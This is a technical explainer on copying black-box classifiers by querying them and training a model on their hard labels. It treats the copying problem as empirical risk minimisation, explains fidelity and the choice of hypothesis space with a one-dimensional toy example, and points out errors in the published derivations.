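# Copying a black-box classifier by querying it: the copy hypothesis space and empirical risk minimisation

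## What does it mean to copy a classifier by querying it?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. A bank's credit model, for example, sorts loan applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default. Most classifiers are built by machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match a set of examples with known correct classes. To copy an existing classifier, someone sends it inputs, records the class it returns for each, and trains a second model on the recorded pairs. This second model, the copy, should return the same class as the original classifier, even on new inputs.

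People copied classifiers by querying them before the practice was called copying. *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers* (Unceta, Nin and Pujol, 2020) gave it a general mathematical form, treating copying as a search through a chosen family of models for the one closest to the original.

The example from here on is a toy classifier whose input is a single number x between 0 and 1. It returns "positive" when x is between 0.3 and 0.6, inclusive, and "negative" otherwise. The *decision boundary* of a classifier is the place where the returned class changes. Here it consists of two points, 0.3 and 0.6. For a classifier with two inputs it would be a curve in the plane, and for one with fifty it would be a surface with too many dimensions to draw.

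Many classifiers compute a *score* for every class, often a probability, and pick the class with the highest score. A credit model might give one applicant a 0.51 probability of repaying and another 0.99. A *hard label* gives only the class, so both applicants are labelled "repays" even though the first was a close call. A *membership query* is an input that the learner chooses and sends to get its label. The term comes from learning theory, and Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, reserve it for the case where only a class label comes back. A membership query at 0.41 to the toy classifier returns only "positive", which doesn't show that the boundary is 0.11 away.

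### The setting and its assumptions

Unceta and colleagues assume that the original classifier's internals are unknown, including what type of model it is, that its training data are lost, and that it returns only hard labels. They also assume that the copier can query it almost freely, and in their main experiments they sent it a million synthetic inputs at a time.

Without the data, the copier has no sample of realistic inputs and has to make some up by drawing them from a probability distribution it chooses, the *query distribution*. The drawn inputs and the labels the original returns for them form the *synthetic set*, which is all the copy learns from. Copying differs from active learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to use as few labels as possible because a human annotator has to supply each one. A copier may also want to save queries, but doesn't have to, because querying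 the original is easy.

Copying also assumes that the copier knows which attributes the classifier takes as input and roughly what range each covers. Without this knowledge, the copier can't choose meaningful queries. For example, if the copier thought the toy classifier's input ran from 0 to 100 and drew queries evenly from that range, only about three in a thousand would land in the positive region.

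The most recent statement of the setting is *Smoothing the Black-Box* (Jiménez and Pujol, 2026), which adds that access is legitimate as well as inexpensive. It compares copying to refactoring, which means rewriting code without changing what it does. In this setting, the copier is the model's owner or someone acting with the owner's consent.

### Why copy instead of training again?

An owner who has a reason to replace a working model could train a new one. Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2020) list four drawbacks of doing so in *Environmental Adaptation and Differential Replication in Machine Learning*. The new model needs clearance from the legal, business, ethics and engineering departments. It is not guaranteed to perform as well as the old one. Repeating the whole development process takes time and money. Retraining also requires the training data, which may no longer exist. Copying clearly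 avoids the need for the training data. It is less clear that it avoids the need for clearance, since a copy is also a new model, and a department that signs off models will want evidence that the copy behaves like the original.

In the cases they describe, the model's decisions are acceptable, but it has to be replaced because it no longer meets other requirements. For example, a company changes its software and the old model won't run on the new system. An auditor wants every model translated into one standard architecture. A regulator asks for explanations that the existing model can't provide.

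The work began with that last problem. *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring* (Unceta, Nin and Pujol, 2018) describes the case of the Spanish bank BBVA, whose regulators expect to be able to inspect a credit model's coefficients. The data covered 1,328 mortgage loans made in Mexico, with 19 attributes each. A gradient-boosted tree, which adds up many small decision trees and is hard to read, classified about 79% of the test cases correctly. A single decision tree copied from it, which a person can read, classified about 74% correctly. In the later paper on copying, Unceta and colleagues report that a decision tree trained directly on the loan data classified only 69% correctly. The comparison favours copying, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because 1,025 of the 1,328 borrowers repaid. Predicting repayment for everybody would have been right about 77% of the time,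 more often than either decision tree.

Unceta and colleagues would sometimes copy a classifier even when its training data are still available. A retrained model can behave quite differently from the old one, which is unacceptable where production rules require stable behaviour. This argument holds only for an owner who wants to keep the old behaviour, including its mistakes. One of the classifiers in their experiments, trained on echocardiogram data, was right 30% of the time, and its copies scored between 30% and 33%.

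### A copy made by hand

Take the toy classifier again, and a copier who knows only that inputs run from 0 to 1. The copier sends ten of them and writes down the labels:

| Input | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | neg. | neg. | neg. | pos. | pos. | pos. | pos. | neg. | neg. | neg. |

Next the copier chooses the set of models the copy may come from, called the *hypothesis space*. In this example, it contains every rule of the form "positive between a and b, negative elsewhere". The copier then trains the copy by finding the values of a and b that best fit the ten pairs.

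*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) sets out the standard definition of "best" for learning in general. It starts from a *loss*, which is a numerical score for a single prediction. Here the loss is 0 if a candidate rule agrees with the recorded label and 1 if it does not. A candidate's *empirical risk* is its average loss over the ten pairs. Its *risk* is its expected loss on a fresh input drawn from a stated distribution. The copier can calculate the empirical risk but wants to know the risk.

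The empirical risk is zero for any a above 0.20 and up to 0.34, combined with any b from 0.56 to just below 0.70. The labels fit all these rules equally well, so the copier follows a convention and puts each end at the midpoint of its gap, at 0.27 and 0.63. The copy returns "positive" on [0.27, 0.63]. It disagrees with the original between 0.27 and 0.3 and between 0.6 and 0.63, which is 6% of inputs if all inputs are equally likely. The narrowest rule that fits, [0.34, 0.56], would have disagreed on 8%, and the widest on almost 20%.

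*Generalisation* is the extent to which good performance on the sample carries over to fresh inputs. *Overfitting* occurs when a model fits its sample so closely that it generalises badly. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate this with a predictor that memorises the sample, returning the recorded label for any input in it and "negative" for everything else. Such a copy matches the toy classifier on all ten queries. On fresh inputs it almost always returns "negative", so it disagrees with the toy classifier everywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, or 30% of the time.

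The memorising rule was never available to the copier above, because the hypothesis space contained only single intervals. A space's *capacity* is how complicated a boundary its models can draw. A single interval has at most two boundary points, while a space that includes memorising rules can pick out any finite set of points. High capacity lets a copy follow an original with a complicated boundary, but it also allows more rules that fit ten labels and are wrong everywhere else. If capacity is too low, the space may contain no rule that matches the original. For example, rules with one threshold, such as "positive above a", cannot reproduce a positive region with negative stretches on both sides, however many queries the copier sends.

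### Accuracy and fidelity

The exercise did not depend on whether the original classifier was right. Copying aims for *fidelity*, which is agreement with the original, rather than *accuracy*, which is the share of real cases for which a model returns the correct class.

Suppose the correct label in the toy example is positive between 0.3 and 0.7. The original classifier is then wrong from 0.6 to 0.7, so its accuracy is 90%. The copy that is positive on [0.27, 0.63] is wrong from 0.27 to 0.3 and from 0.63 to 0.7, so its accuracy is also 90%, yet it disagrees with the original on 6% of inputs. A second candidate, positive on [0.3, 0.7], is always correct but agrees with the original on only 90% of inputs, compared with 94% for the first, so it is a worse copy despite being a more accurate classifier.

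Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, point out that accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the original is imperfect, because a faithful copy has to reproduce errors that an accurate copy has to correct. Unceta and colleagues go a little too far when they write that the original's accuracy is an upper bound on the copy's. In their results on the iris flower data, the original had an accuracy of 0.93 and a decision-tree copy had 0.95. The copy scored higher because it disagreed with the original on about 2% of cases and happened to be right, though those disagreements still count as copying errors.

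In a larger example from the same paper, a copy matched the original's accuracy but had low fidelity. The data describe 887,379 loans from the lending website Lending Club, about 8% of which went bad. The original, a neural network, had an accuracy of 0.63. Its copy, a simpler network, also averaged 0.63, but the two disagreed on 45% of the real loans.

The copy disagreed with the original on 45% of real applicants, which is barely better than chance. The original flagged 59% of the bad loans and cleared 63% of the good ones, so it flagged about 39% of all loans. A model that flagged 39% of loans at random would disagree with it about 47% of the time. The matching accuracy figures concealed how often the two models disagreed. On invented inputs drawn in the same way as the copy's training inputs, the copy and the original disagreed on only 4%. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless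 we know which inputs it was measured on, and Jagielski and colleagues account for this by defining fidelity as agreement over a stated distribution of inputs.

### Where the idea comes from

The first people to train one model on another's answers mostly wanted a model they could read. Neural networks of the early 1990s often classified better than decision trees, but they stored what they had learned in large tables of numbers. *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, proposed in 1994 that extracting rules from a network is itself a learning problem, and an unusually convenient one because the learner can get the network's label for any input. Their next method, TREPAN, came a year later and is described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. The learner sees the network's class labels and its training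 data, and uses the training data to generate plausible new inputs. It considers at least 1,000 labelled inputs before choosing each branching question, and in the experiments it stopped at 15 such questions so that a person could follow the tree. The paper already reported accuracy separately from fidelity, which is how often the tree agrees with the network. On heart-disease data the tree was right about 81.8% of patients, against 84.5% for the network, and agreed with the network on 94.1%.

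By the 2000s the motive had shifted to making classifiers smaller. The best ones were often ensembles, collections of models that vote, which took up too much memory and time. Zeng and Martinez (2000), in *Using a Neural Network to Approximate an Ensemble of Classifiers*, trained one network on inputs sampled to resemble the original training data and labelled by querying the ensemble. Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006), in *Model compression*, considered ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers and devices as small as hearing aids. In model compression, the learner uses the large model's scores on unlabelled data to train a small, fast model that is meant to be about as accurate. Ba and Caruana (2014), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, reported that the compressed networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

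Distillation, the best-known relative of copying, grew out of this. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) train a small model on the class probabilities of a large one, usually over the same training set. The probabilities carry information that a hard label discards. For example, an image of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors after ordinary training and 74 after distillation from a large network that made 67.

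Distillation provides richer training material than copying does, and it also has a different goal. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean want good performance on test data, so they also train on the correct labels when they have them. They observe that a small model usually can't match the large one exactly, and that it helps if its deviations lean towards the correct answer. In copying, every such deviation is a loss of fidelity.

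Model extraction uses the same procedure as an attack. Tramèr and colleagues describe an attacker who pays for each query, often receives confidence scores along with the label, and wants near-perfect agreement with the original model from as few queries as possible. Copying also aims for near-perfect agreement, but it doesn't need to keep the number of queries low or to have confidence scores.

Work on copying itself began with a 2018 paper on credit scoring, which already contains the two-step method of drawing inputs and then training on the original's labels. In *Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies*, Unceta, Palacios and colleagues (2019) studied how to choose the inputs, and the general theory followed in January 2020. Later that year, Unceta and colleagues grouped the ways of passing on a model's behaviour by what the learner can access. Retraining requires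 the data but not the old model, while distillation requires both. Other methods require no data but use the model's internals. Copying requires the least, since it uses only synthetic inputs and the model's hard labels for them.

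## How does copying become a problem of empirical risk minimisation?

The copier in the toy example looked for the interval that best fitted ten labels, without a theory to justify that choice. Unceta and colleagues supply one. They start from a question about probabilities, turn it into a search for the most probable copy, and end by minimising the average disagreement between copy and original plus a penalty on the copy's parameters. Learning theorists call this regularised empirical risk minimisation. The method is sound, but some of the steps used to derive it are not, and the derivation's last line, taken literally, can produce a useless copy.

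### From a prediction to the most probable copy

Let θ be the copy's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the toy example, θ is the pair (a, b), the two ends of the interval. Let f_O(x) be the class the original returns on input x, and f_C(x, θ) the class a copy with parameters θ returns.

Unceta and colleagues begin with P(y | f_O, x), the probability that a new input x gets the label y, given the original. They bring in the copy by averaging over every possible value of θ:

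P(y | f_O, x) = ∫ P(y | θ, x) P(θ | f_O) dθ

Each possible copy contributes its own prediction for x, weighted by the *posterior* P(θ | f_O), the probability of θ given the original's behaviour. The formula assumes that the original adds nothing to the prediction once θ is fixed, and that knowing which input will come next doesn't help build the copy. Neither assumption is controversial, since a copy that still had to consult the original would not replace it.

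Nobody can deploy an average over all possible copies as a single decision tree. Unceta and colleagues therefore assume that the posterior is a *point mass*, with all its weight on one value θ*, and they take that value to be the most probable one:

θ* = arg max_θ P(θ | f_O)

Here "arg max" means the value of θ at which the expression is largest.

In the toy example, this assumption discards useful information about uncertainty. The ten labels fit many intervals equally well, with a anywhere between 0.20 and 0.34. If all intervals were equally probable beforehand, those that fit the labels remain equally probable. About 36% of them contain the input 0.25, so the full average would give that input a 0.36 probability of being positive, whereas a single interval would only label it positive or negative. The posterior also has no single peak here, so the arg max doesn't pick out one copy. Unceta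 and colleagues apply the assumption to the posterior given the whole of f_O. In the toy example it then loses nothing, because the labels of all inputs would determine that a is 0.3 and b is 0.6, but a real copier has only some of the labels.

### Bringing in the queries

Since the copier learns about f_O only through queries, Unceta and colleagues draw inputs z from a query distribution P_Z and maximise an average instead:

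θ* = arg max_θ ∫ P(θ | f_O(z)) dP_Z(z)

The integral is an average over inputs, weighted by how often P_Z produces them, so P_Z determines where the copy has to resemble the original. An owner who still has the training data could set P_Z equal to the distribution of those data. Unceta and colleagues point out that with this choice, if two classes lie far apart and the boundary runs through the empty space between them, the copy will match the original wherever real data lie but may behave quite differently near the boundary.

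They introduce this average as the practical way to carry out the maximisation, without deriving it, and it doesn't follow from the line before. Each term is a posterior based on a single answer. Evidence from several answers combines by multiplication, so if the labels are independent given θ, the posterior after N answers is proportional to

P(θ) × P(f_O(z₁) | θ) × … × P(f_O(z_N) | θ)

The difference matters for a copy that does very well on some queries and very badly on others. If the copy gives probability zero to even one recorded label, the product is zero, which rules the copy out, but it can still have the highest average of single-answer posteriors.

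### Bayes' rule and Jensen's inequality

The next step is to take the logarithm of the average, which leaves the best θ where it was because the logarithm is an increasing function. Unceta and colleagues then apply Bayes' rule inside the integral:

P(θ | f_O(z)) = P(f_O(z) | θ) P(θ) / P(f_O(z))

P(f_O(z) | θ) is the *likelihood*, the probability that the copy assigns to the label the original returned. P(θ) is the *prior*, the probability of θ before any queries. The denominator is the probability of that label averaged over all copies, so it doesn't depend on θ.

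At this point the logarithm stands outside an average, where it can't break the fraction into separate terms. Jensen's inequality offers a way in. For the logarithm, the average of the logs is never greater than the log of the average, so moving the logarithm inside gives a lower bound on the original expression. Unceta and colleagues maximise the bound. The denominator becomes a separate term without θ in it, they drop it, and what remains is

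θ* = arg max_θ [ ∫ log P(f_O(z) | θ) dP_Z(z) + log P(θ) ]

They add in a footnote that maximising the lower bound also maximises the original function, and that only the optimal values may differ. This is wrong because the gap between the bound and the original function changes with θ, so the θ that maximises the bound need not maximise the original function.

Two queries are enough for a counterexample. Suppose P_Z produces each with probability 1/2, and the copier considers three copies with equal prior probability. The table uses natural logarithms.

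| Copy | Likelihood, query 1 | Likelihood, query 2 | Average likelihood | Average log-likelihood | Average posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | −0.86 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | −1.26 | 0.30 |

Copy A has the highest average log-likelihood, so it maximises the bound. Copy B has the highest average posterior, so it maximises the expression that Unceta and colleagues set out to maximise. Including copy C makes the denominator in Bayes' rule 0.5 for both queries, so the average posterior ranks the copies in the same order as the average likelihood. With only A and B, the denominators would be 0.7 and 0.35, and A would also have the higher average posterior.

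Fortunately the bound is the better objective. Multiplying the likelihoods, as the posterior after both answers requires, gives 0.25 for A and 0.18 for B, so A really is the more probable copy. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, which is why the average log-likelihood agrees with the product. Someone who started from the posterior after N answers, took its logarithm and divided by N would get

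(1/N) Σ log P(f_O(z_j) | θ) + (1/N) log P(θ)

plus a term without θ, and would never need Jensen's inequality. The weight on the prior is the one thing that changes. Under Bayes' rule the prior counts for less as answers accumulate, whereas in the published derivation its weight stays the same however many queries the copier sends. With a million queries that is a millionfold difference, although a copier who tunes the strength of the penalty by hand will never notice it.

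The shorter derivation in *Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies* has the same gap. It goes from the averaged posterior to a sum of losses in one step, with no mention of a bound.

### From probabilities to losses

The objective so far consists of log-probabilities, and most training procedures work with losses. To connect the two, Unceta and colleagues assume that both probabilities have an exponential form:

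P(f_O(z) | θ) ∝ exp(−γ₁ ℓ₁(f_C(z, θ), f_O(z)))

P(θ) ∝ exp(−γ₂ ℓ₂(θ, θ⁺))

The symbol ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor". The loss ℓ₁ measures how far the copy's answer is from the original's, θ⁺ is a prior guess at the parameters, ℓ₂ measures the distance from that guess, and γ₁ and γ₂ are positive constants. The logarithm cancels the exponential, and maximising a negative quantity is the same as minimising the positive one, so the problem becomes

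θ* = arg min_θ [ ∫ γ₁ ℓ₁(f_C(z, θ), f_O(z)) dP_Z(z) + γ₂ ℓ₂(θ, θ⁺) ]

This is the regularised risk. The integral is the expected disagreement between copy and original, and the other term, the *regularisation* term, is a penalty that grows as the parameters move away from the prior guess. Only the ratio of γ₂ to γ₁ affects which parameters minimise the risk. In the toy example, any positive γ₂ breaks the tie among the intervals that fit all ten labels. A copier whose prior guess was [0.25, 0.65] ends up with that interval, since it fits the labels and incurs no penalty. It disagrees with the original on 10% of inputs, compared with 6% for the interval with its ends at the midpoints, so how much the penalty helps depends on how good the prior guess is.

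The agree-or-disagree loss of the toy example is called the *0/1 loss*. With this loss, two classes and γ₁ equal to 2, the exponential form gives a probability of 0.88 to the label the copy returns and 0.12 to the other one, at every input. These probabilities set how heavily each disagreement counts against a copy. They don't describe noise in the original's answers, since the original is not random.

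The ∝ sign is also valid only if the constant that makes the label probabilities add up to one doesn't depend on θ. For the 0/1 loss, this constant is the same for every copy. For a loss that depends on the copy's score, such as the squared distance between the score and a label of −1 or +1, the constant changes with the score, so the derivation drops a term that could have changed the result.

*A Scalable and Efficient Iterative Method for Copying Machine Learning Classifiers* (Statuto, Unceta and colleagues, 2022) contains a related mistake. It returns to the probabilistic form to prove that copies trained on growing sets of queries converge, and a footnote there equates the θ with the least average loss and the θ with the greatest average of exp(−γℓ). The copies in the table refute this too. If γ is 1 and the loss ℓ is minus the log-likelihood, the usual training loss for neural network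 classifiers, copy A has losses of 0.69 and 0.69, and copy B has losses of 0.11 and 1.61. A has the lower average loss (0.69 against 0.86), but B has the higher average of exp(−ℓ) (0.55 against 0.50).

The footnote does hold for the 0/1 loss. There, exp(−γℓ) takes only two values, one for agreement and a smaller one for disagreement, so both averages depend only on the share of queries on which the models disagree. Copying papers mostly report the 0/1 loss, but gradient-based training can't use it, because a tiny change in the parameters usually changes no label, which leaves the gradient at zero. The convergence theorems of Statuto and colleagues concern a sum of probabilities. For a network trained on a smoother loss, the footnote doesn't extend them to the average loss that training minimises.

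### Fidelity error and empirical fidelity error

With γ₁ set aside, the integral in the regularised risk is the *fidelity error* of the copy:

R(θ) = E[ ℓ(f_C(z, θ), f_O(z)) ], with z drawn from P_Z

The letter E stands for the expected value, or long-run average. This is the ordinary definition of risk with the original's label in place of the correct one. For the 0/1 loss it becomes a probability:

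R(θ) = P_Z( f_C(z, θ) ≠ f_O(z) )

Unceta and colleagues also code the two classes as −1 and +1 and write the same quantity as

R(θ) = ½ ∫ |f_O(z) − f_C(z, θ)| dP_Z(z)

The difference between the labels is 0 where the models agree and 2 in absolute value where they don't, which explains the factor of one half. Under uniform queries, the copy that is positive on [0.27, 0.63] has a fidelity error of 0.06, the 6% disagreement found earlier. If P_Z were uniform between 0.2 and 0.4, the same copy's error would be 0.15, and it would be zero if P_Z covered only inputs above 0.7.

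The *empirical fidelity error*, which the copier can compute, is the average loss over the N queries actually sent:

R_emp(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_C(z_j, θ), f_O(z_j))

For the 0/1 loss, the empirical error is the share of queries on which the copy and the original disagree. In the toy example, a copy that always returns "negative" has an empirical error of 0.4, because four of the ten queries are labelled positive. Its true error is 0.3.

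One of the formulas that Unceta and colleagues give for estimating the error needs a correction. In a passage that assumes the copy's family contains an exact match for the original, they split the 0/1 error by class. The exact version, with integrals, is right. In the version for a finite sample they divide the sum over positive queries by the number of positive queries, and the sum over negative queries by the number of negative ones:

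½ − (1/2N₊) Σ₊ f_C(z_j, θ) + (1/2N₋) Σ₋ f_C(z_j, θ)

A perfect copy returns +1 on every positive query and −1 on every negative one, so the formula gives ½ − ½ − ½ = −½, but an error rate cannot be negative. Dividing both sums by the total N corrects the formula.

The slip can also change which copy looks better, because the printed formula gives the two classes equal weight regardless of how much of the input range each occupies. With a large uniform sample in the toy example, a copy that is positive on [0.3, 0.95] scores 0 on the printed formula, and the "always negative" copy scores 0.5. But the first copy disagrees with the original on 35% of inputs, and "always negative" disagrees on only 30%.

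### Why the same minimisation cannot choose the queries

In the last line of the derivation, Unceta and colleagues replace the integral with an average over a finite set of queries Z, and minimise over the parameters and the queries together:

(θ*, Z*) = arg min over θ and Z of [ (1/N) Σ γ₁ ℓ₁(f_C(z_j, θ), f_O(z_j)) + γ₂ ℓ₂(θ, θ⁺) ]

They call this a double optimisation. As printed, it can be solved by choosing queries that don't expose the copy's mistakes. In the toy example, suppose every query lies above 0.6. The original classifier labels them all negative, so a copy that always returns "negative" has an empirical fidelity error of zero, the minimum. Its true fidelity error under uniform queries is 0.3, because it misses the whole positive region. A copy that always returns "positive" also has zero empirical error if every query lies between 0.3 and 0.6, but its true error is 0.7.

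Nearly any copy can reach zero in this way, since it only has to agree with the original at one input, which the copier can then query N times. The penalty makes this worse because it is smallest when θ equals the prior guess θ⁺. The joint minimum is therefore the prior guess, with all the queries placed where that guess is right. Suppose the prior guess was the interval [0.8, 0.9]. It agrees with the original at 0.1, so querying only 0.1 brings the whole expression to zero. The resulting copy is still the prior guess, which is wrong on 40% of inputs.

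Random queries can mislead a copier in the same direction, but only by chance, whereas joint minimisation selects for misleading samples. The chance that ten uniform queries all miss the positive region is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. For fifty queries it is less than one in 50 million.

Unceta and colleagues clearly meant to choose synthetic points that make the gap between the empirical and the true fidelity error small, rather than the empirical error itself. Right after the formula, they ask which set of points makes the finite sum the best approximation to the integral, and the companion paper on sampling takes up the same question. In the toy example, the "always negative" copy has a true error of 0.3. The ten queries used there give an empirical error of 0.4, while ten evenly spaced queries at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 include three positive ones and give exactly 0.3.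 Queries taken only from above 0.6 give an empirical error of 0, which is the lowest of the three sets but the furthest from the true value.

The evenly spaced queries can also misjudge a copy's error. On them, the interval [0.27, 0.63] has an error of zero, but its true error is 0.06. A good set of queries has to estimate the error well for every candidate copy, because the copier doesn't know in advance which one training will select.

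The joint form nonetheless appears in later work. Jiménez and Pujol still write the problem as minimising the empirical fidelity error over both the parameters and the queries. Like Statuto and colleagues, they also describe a version that looks for the copy of least capacity within a tolerance of the best empirical error. Free choice of the queries undermines this version too, since a constant copy is about as simple as a copy can be. In their sequential algorithm, Statuto and colleagues instead choose the queries that maximise the current copy's error.

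This doesn't invalidate the experiments with *single-pass* copies, because the copier doesn't carry out the joint minimisation in them. In the procedure Statuto and colleagues describe, the copier draws a large set of inputs at random from a fixed distribution, then minimises the empirical fidelity error over the parameters alone.

### The direct route

The single-pass procedure needs no posterior to justify it. A copier can state the problem directly:

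1. Choose a loss and a query distribution P_Z, and define the fidelity error R(θ) as the expected loss under P_Z.
2. Draw N inputs independently from P_Z, without regard to how any candidate copy performs on them, and record the original's labels.
3. Within the chosen family of models, find the θ that minimises the average loss R_emp(θ) on those inputs, with a penalty on θ if the copier wants one.

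This is standard empirical risk minimisation, with the original classifier supplying the labels. It doesn't need the point mass, Jensen's inequality or the exponential form. It also loses the interpretation of the penalty as a prior belief about the parameters, which was the main benefit of the longer derivation. A copier who wants that interpretation can get it from the posterior after N answers.

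When P_Z is fixed before training and the N queries are drawn from it, the empirical fidelity error of any copy specified in advance has a mean, over repeated draws, equal to the copy's fidelity error. For the "always negative" copy under uniform queries, that mean is 0.3 for every N. The equality no longer holds in general if the copier picks the queries to suit the copy. Learning theory addresses how many queries are needed for the two errors to be close across a whole family of copies.

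The direct statement also narrows the claim that copying is a different kind of problem from learning. In the paper on sampling, the double optimisation distinguishes copying from regularised empirical risk minimisation. Without it, the minimisation is the standard one, and any difference must come from the setting, in which the classifier readily supplies hard labels that are always consistent with one fixed function. Unceta and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that their theory highlights the "differences with that of learning", but changed this to "highlighting its properties" in the version for the journal IEEE Access.

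The trained copy's empirical error tends to underestimate its true error, because the minimisation selects the copy for its low empirical error. The interval [0.27, 0.63], for example, had an empirical error of 0 on its ten queries but a true error of 0.06. Measuring the error on a second, independent set of queries removes this bias. Jiménez and Pujol therefore measure the 0/1 fidelity error of their copies on a separate large sample, drawn uniformly from the region of interest.

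## What is the copy hypothesis space, and what does its choice decide?

Empirical risk minimisation finds the best copy within a chosen hypothesis space, called the *copy hypothesis space* and written H_C. This might contain all decision trees of depth five, for example, or all neural networks with two hidden layers of a given size. If no member of H_C matches the original on every input, the fidelity error generally cannot fall below some minimum above zero, however many queries are made.

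### Functions and parameters

Let Θ be the set of parameter values that the copier allows. Each θ in Θ gives one rule for labelling inputs, and H_C collects those rules:

H_C = { f_C(·, θ) : θ in Θ }

H_C is therefore a set of functions, while Θ is a set of numbers or lists of numbers. Unceta and colleagues use H_C for both. In their derivation it is the parameter space they integrate over, and in a later diagram it is a region of models that may or may not include the original. Statuto and colleagues give the two sets separate symbols.

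The sets differ because many parameter values can produce the same function. In the toy example, an interval copy whose lower end is above its upper end classifies no point as positive, so (0.7, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.5) define the same classifier. In a neural network, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of parameters but not any output.

The fidelity error depends only on the function the copy computes, whereas the regularisation penalty depends on the copy's parameters, θ. Unceta and colleagues overlook this when they discuss choosing the copy of least capacity among those with nearly the lowest empirical error. They write that the solution is unique if the capacity measure is convex in θ, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. The sum of squared parameters is convex, but swapping two hidden units in a network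 changes neither this sum nor the network's errors. Swapping two units in one solution therefore gives a second solution, unless the units are identical.

### Copying as projection

*Risk mitigation in algorithmic accountability* (Unceta, Nin and Pujol, 2020) describes a copy as an "approximated projection operator" that takes a model into a target set of hypotheses. Projecting a point onto a line means finding the nearest point on the line. Here, the original classifier corresponds to the point, H_C to the line, and the fidelity error to the distance. With the 0/1 loss, the fidelity error has most of the properties of a distance. It is the same in both directions, and for any three classifiers f, g and h, the distance from f to h is never more than the distance from f to g plus the distance from g to h. However, two different classifiers are at distance zero if they differ only on inputs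 that the query distribution never produces.

To see what "closest" depends on, suppose H_C contains only one-sided rules: "positive when x is at most t", "positive when x is at least t", "always negative" and "always positive". A decision tree with a single question can represent exactly these rules. The toy classifier's two boundary points divide the input range into three regions, and every one-sided rule gets at least one region wrong. "Always negative" is wrong in the middle, "at most 0.6" is wrong on the left, and "at least 0.3" is wrong on the right. A threshold inside a region never gives a lower error than the better of that region's two ends. The lowest possible error is therefore the probability of the least likely region.

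| Probability of left / middle / right | Error of "always negative" | Error of "x at most 0.6" | Error of "x at least 0.3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 / 0.30 / 0.40 (uniform) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 0.45 / 0.30 / 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Every row has the same original and hypothesis space, but the closest copy is "at most 0.6" in the second row and "at least 0.3" in the third. Those two copies disagree on 70% of the input range, everywhere outside the middle region. The query distribution therefore determines which copy counts as the best one, even when the copier chooses it for convenience.

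The loss also affects which copy is chosen. Suppose it weights a missed positive twice as heavily as a false alarm. Under uniform queries, "always negative" then has an average loss of 0.60, while "at most 0.6" stays at 0.30, so the tie in the first row disappears. Jiménez and Pujol go further and replace the labels with signed distances to the original's boundary, so the copy has to match those distances instead.

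With the plain 0/1 loss and uniform queries, the candidates do tie, so the projection is not unique. A point always has exactly one nearest point on a line because a line is *closed* (it contains its limit points) and *convex* (it contains everything between any two of its points). Sets of classifiers are usually not convex. For example, the midpoint between "always negative" and "at most 0.6" is not a classifier, because it returns half a label where the two disagree.

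The tied copies disagree on 60% of inputs. With a large uniform sample, training picks "always negative" if more queries fall on the left than in the middle, and a rule close to "at most 0.6" if fewer do. Both outcomes are equally likely, however large the sample is. An owner who repeated the copying with fresh queries could therefore get a very different model with the same error, which is a problem if the purpose of copying is to keep behaviour stable.

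A small change in the original can have the same effect. If its positive region ended at 0.59, the closest one-sided copy would be "always negative", with an error of 0.29. If it ended at 0.61, the closest would be "at most 0.61", with an error of 0.30. The two originals differ on 2% of inputs, but their closest copies differ on 61%. Neural networks of a fixed architecture have a similar problem. *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (2020) cites a 1999 result that no continuous method assigns each target its best approximation by such networks.

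### When there is no closest copy

In some families, every copy can be improved on. For example, suppose the original takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and returns "positive" when their sum is at most 1. Its boundary is the diagonal of a square. Suppose also that H_C is the set of all decision trees with finitely many questions, each about one input. The boundary of such a tree consists of horizontal and vertical pieces, so it can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. A staircase with k equal steps disagrees with the original on 1/(4k) of the square, which is 25% for one step and 1% for 25 steps. Adding steps always reduces the disagreement, but no tree reaches zero, so there is no closest tree. If the copier caps the number of questions, a closest tree exists, with an error above zero.

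*Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) studies the same problem for networks of fixed size. The sets of functions these networks can compute are generally neither convex nor closed. A best approximation may not exist for shallow networks built from the S-shaped logistic function, while for networks built from hard steps it exists but may not be unique. *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* adds that the sets are closed if the parameters have a fixed bound, so networks that approach a function outside their set must have parameters that grow without limit.

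These results concern a network's continuous score and matter less for its labels. For example, an original might be positive when x is at least 0.3, and a copy's score might be an S-shaped curve centred on 0.3. Increasing the copy's weight makes the curve steeper but never turns it into a step. The copy's labels are still correct at every positive weight if the copier labels an input positive when the score is at least one half. In practice, the copier would see the weights keep growing during training while the labels stay the same.

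None of these difficulties arises in the toy example if H_C contains all intervals, because it then includes the interval from 0.3 to 0.6, which has zero error under every query distribution. Learning theorists call this the *realisable* case, and they call the setting *agnostic* when H_C need not contain an exact match. Even in the realisable case, the choice of query distribution affects how easily training finds the exact match.

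### Three sources of error

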